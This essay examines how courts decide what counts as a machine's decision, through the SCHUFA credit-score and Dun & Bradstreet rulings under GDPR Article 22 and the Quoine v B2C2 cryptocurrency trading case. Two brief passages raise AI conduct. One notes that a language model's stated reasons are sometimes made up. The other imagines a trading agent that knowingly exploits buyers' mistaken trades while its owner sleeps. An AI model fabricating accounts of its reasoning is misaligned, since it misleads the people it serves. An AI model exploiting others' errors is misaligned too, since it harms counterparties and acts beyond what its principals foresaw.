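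## A credit score in court: what the law counts as a machine's decision

It can be hard to say whether an attack came from a language model or from the software around it, but when someone has lost money or failed to get a loan, judges have to say whether there was a decision and who must answer for it. In two well-known cases they did this without asking whether a machine had beliefs or goals. One was about a German credit score, and the other about programs that traded cryptocurrency at 250 times the market price.

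### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as they did. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its methods, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

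The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

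SCHUFA's argument makes some intuitive sense. A probability of repayment is a prediction, and a forecaster who says it will probably rain hasn't decided to cancel the cricket match. On this view, only the bank made a decision about OQ.

The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court concluded that the word was broad enough to cover calculating a credit score. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the referring German court's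 finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision in itself, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. Applicants would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank couldn't give one, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores.

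A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) questions whether a score is clearly a decision and points out that the ruling depends on the finding about what banks do. One bank might refuse everyone whose score is below a cut-off, while staff at another treat the score as one factor among many and often lend to people with low scores. Under the ruling, the same calculation would be a decision at the first bank but probably not at the second, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the software.

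The court was deciding whom Article 22 protects, so it makes sense to look at what happens to the applicant. This result would be strange as an account of when a machine chooses, because choosing depends on how a system reaches its output, not on what a customer does with it afterwards. The court's test resembles List's condition of causal control, except that a number can make the difference instead of an intentional state, so a decision in this legal sense doesn't require a cognizer.

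The court didn't decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the German judges to check whether a German legal provision on credit scoring authorised what SCHUFA did and contained the necessary safeguards.

### Explaining a refusal

Once a score counts as a decision, the person it affects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with how much a company must disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she needed much more, including the formula,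 the data that went into it and the value she had received for each factor.

The Court of Justice of the EU held, according to its press release, that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Thomas Helbing's summary of the case, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, says that this means explaining the procedure and principles, but not disclosing the algorithm. A company that believes the information includes a trade secret must give that information to a court or supervisory authority to assess, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

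This explains how a company used someone's data without assuming that the software had reasons. The difference would matter if a lender used a language model, because the reasons in a model's output are sometimes made up, as Qwen's seem to have been with the volume tool. A made-up reason wouldn't help CK challenge a refusal, because she might dispute a factor that had made no difference. To give her a useful explanation, the company would need evidence of what the output depended on. It could, for example, change her address or age in the input and run the assessment again.

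Since these rulings, the European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a 2025 package of changes to EU digital law. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seemed to have dropped that amendment, according to the digital rights network EDRi (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position only on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Earlier that month, Ströbele Romero described the camps in Parliament as still far apart (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). So in late October 2026, Article 22 was still in force as the court had interpreted it.

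### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Judges find it harder to avoid questions about minds when a legal rule depends on what somebody knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this difficulty in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making on it, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to trade with. Its program based these offers on prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to those prices and stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin.

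By 19 April there were very few offers left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price to repay the loans. Another trader, B2C2, used software that normally set its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed it, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few offers. B2C2's software now offered ether at about that price, and the exchange's software bought it. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the normal rate of around 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12.

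Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party only should have known about the mistake but took advantage of it unconscionably. The judges therefore had to decide what B2C2 knew, although nobody there was aware of the trades when the programs made them.

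Four of the five judges looked to Boonen's state of mind. They noted that B2C2's program was deterministic: it always produced the same output from the same input. It could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the relevant knowledge was his. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

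The evidence suggested that he didn't. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen included the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had first set a much higher price, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. The majority also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which wasn't a mistake about a term of the contracts. The contracts were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

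The commentators Low and Mik objected to this approach because a programmer would have to be a Nostradamus to know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer would only have to foresee the type of mistake, and that anything learned up to the moment of the contract also counts. If Boonen had heard that Quoine's program was broken and left his own running to exploit it, it wouldn't have helped B2C2 that he had written the code innocently.

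### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought the court should ask whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have seen at once that there had been a fundamental error. If so, he thought, a court should be able to reverse the trades, as long as this didn't harm innocent third parties.

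Mance objected that the majority's test left out the circumstances of the actual trades. Under that test, Quoine could win only by showing that Boonen had known, or should have known, in advance that *every* trade at 10 bitcoin would result from a mistake. Boonen didn't know this because he could imagine very unusual market conditions that might also produce a trade at that price, even though no such conditions existed that night.

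The majority thought it artificial to imagine people looking over the trades, because both sides had agreed to deal through programs and could have bargained for a right to review the results. Their approach gives traders more certainty that a sale is final, but it also entitled B2C2 to a windfall that its own director recognised as the result of a breakdown as soon as he saw it. Mance's test seems fairer in a case this extreme, though it would be harder to apply if the price were only two or three times the normal rate.

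Hayles says trading algorithms draw inferences and make decisions, but none of the five judges had to consider whether B2C2's program did either. The majority relied on what the programmer knew, and Mance on what a reasonable trader would have realised. A court can use either test to decide who must bear the loss, even if the program has no beliefs about ether.

### If the system had beliefs

Even if SCHUFA's software really believed that OQ wouldn't repay, almost nothing would change under Article 22. The score would still come from automated processing, and the bank would still refuse her. Where the article gives people a right to human intervention, a second machine with beliefs wouldn't satisfy it. SCHUFA would also still be accountable, since having a belief doesn't by itself make software morally or legally responsible.

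Contract law might change more, because its rule about mistakes depends on knowledge. The trial judge in Quoine's case expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when a non-deterministic system makes a contract without a person involved at the time.

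Suppose a trading agent built on a language model writes in its chain of thought that the exchange's price feed has failed and that buyers are paying 10 bitcoin by mistake, and then offers them more ether. Its programmers never anticipated this, and its owner is asleep. If a court simply applied the majority's test, it would probably find that nobody at the company knew about the mistake, so the company could keep the bitcoin. If an employee had written the same note, a court might well treat the company as knowing what the employee knew.

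A court could extend that rule to the agent. But it might then have to ask whether the agent knew about the mistake or only produced a sentence about one, and whether that sentence was connected to the offer. Researchers study such questions with probes and steering, but their answers so far are rarely clear enough to decide a lawsuit. Mance's test would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent knew.

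Determinism is also not quite the right test. The majority treated "same input, same output" as another way of saying that a program can't develop its own responses. A language model that always takes the most probable token is deterministic, at least in principle, but its developers didn't write its responses and often can't predict them. If Boonen had added a tiny random amount to each price, his program would no longer have been deterministic, but his knowledge would have mattered just as much, because he had decided in advance what the program would do when offers ran out. Nobody decided that for the imagined trading agent, so courts would need a different rule for it even if they were certain that it had no mind.
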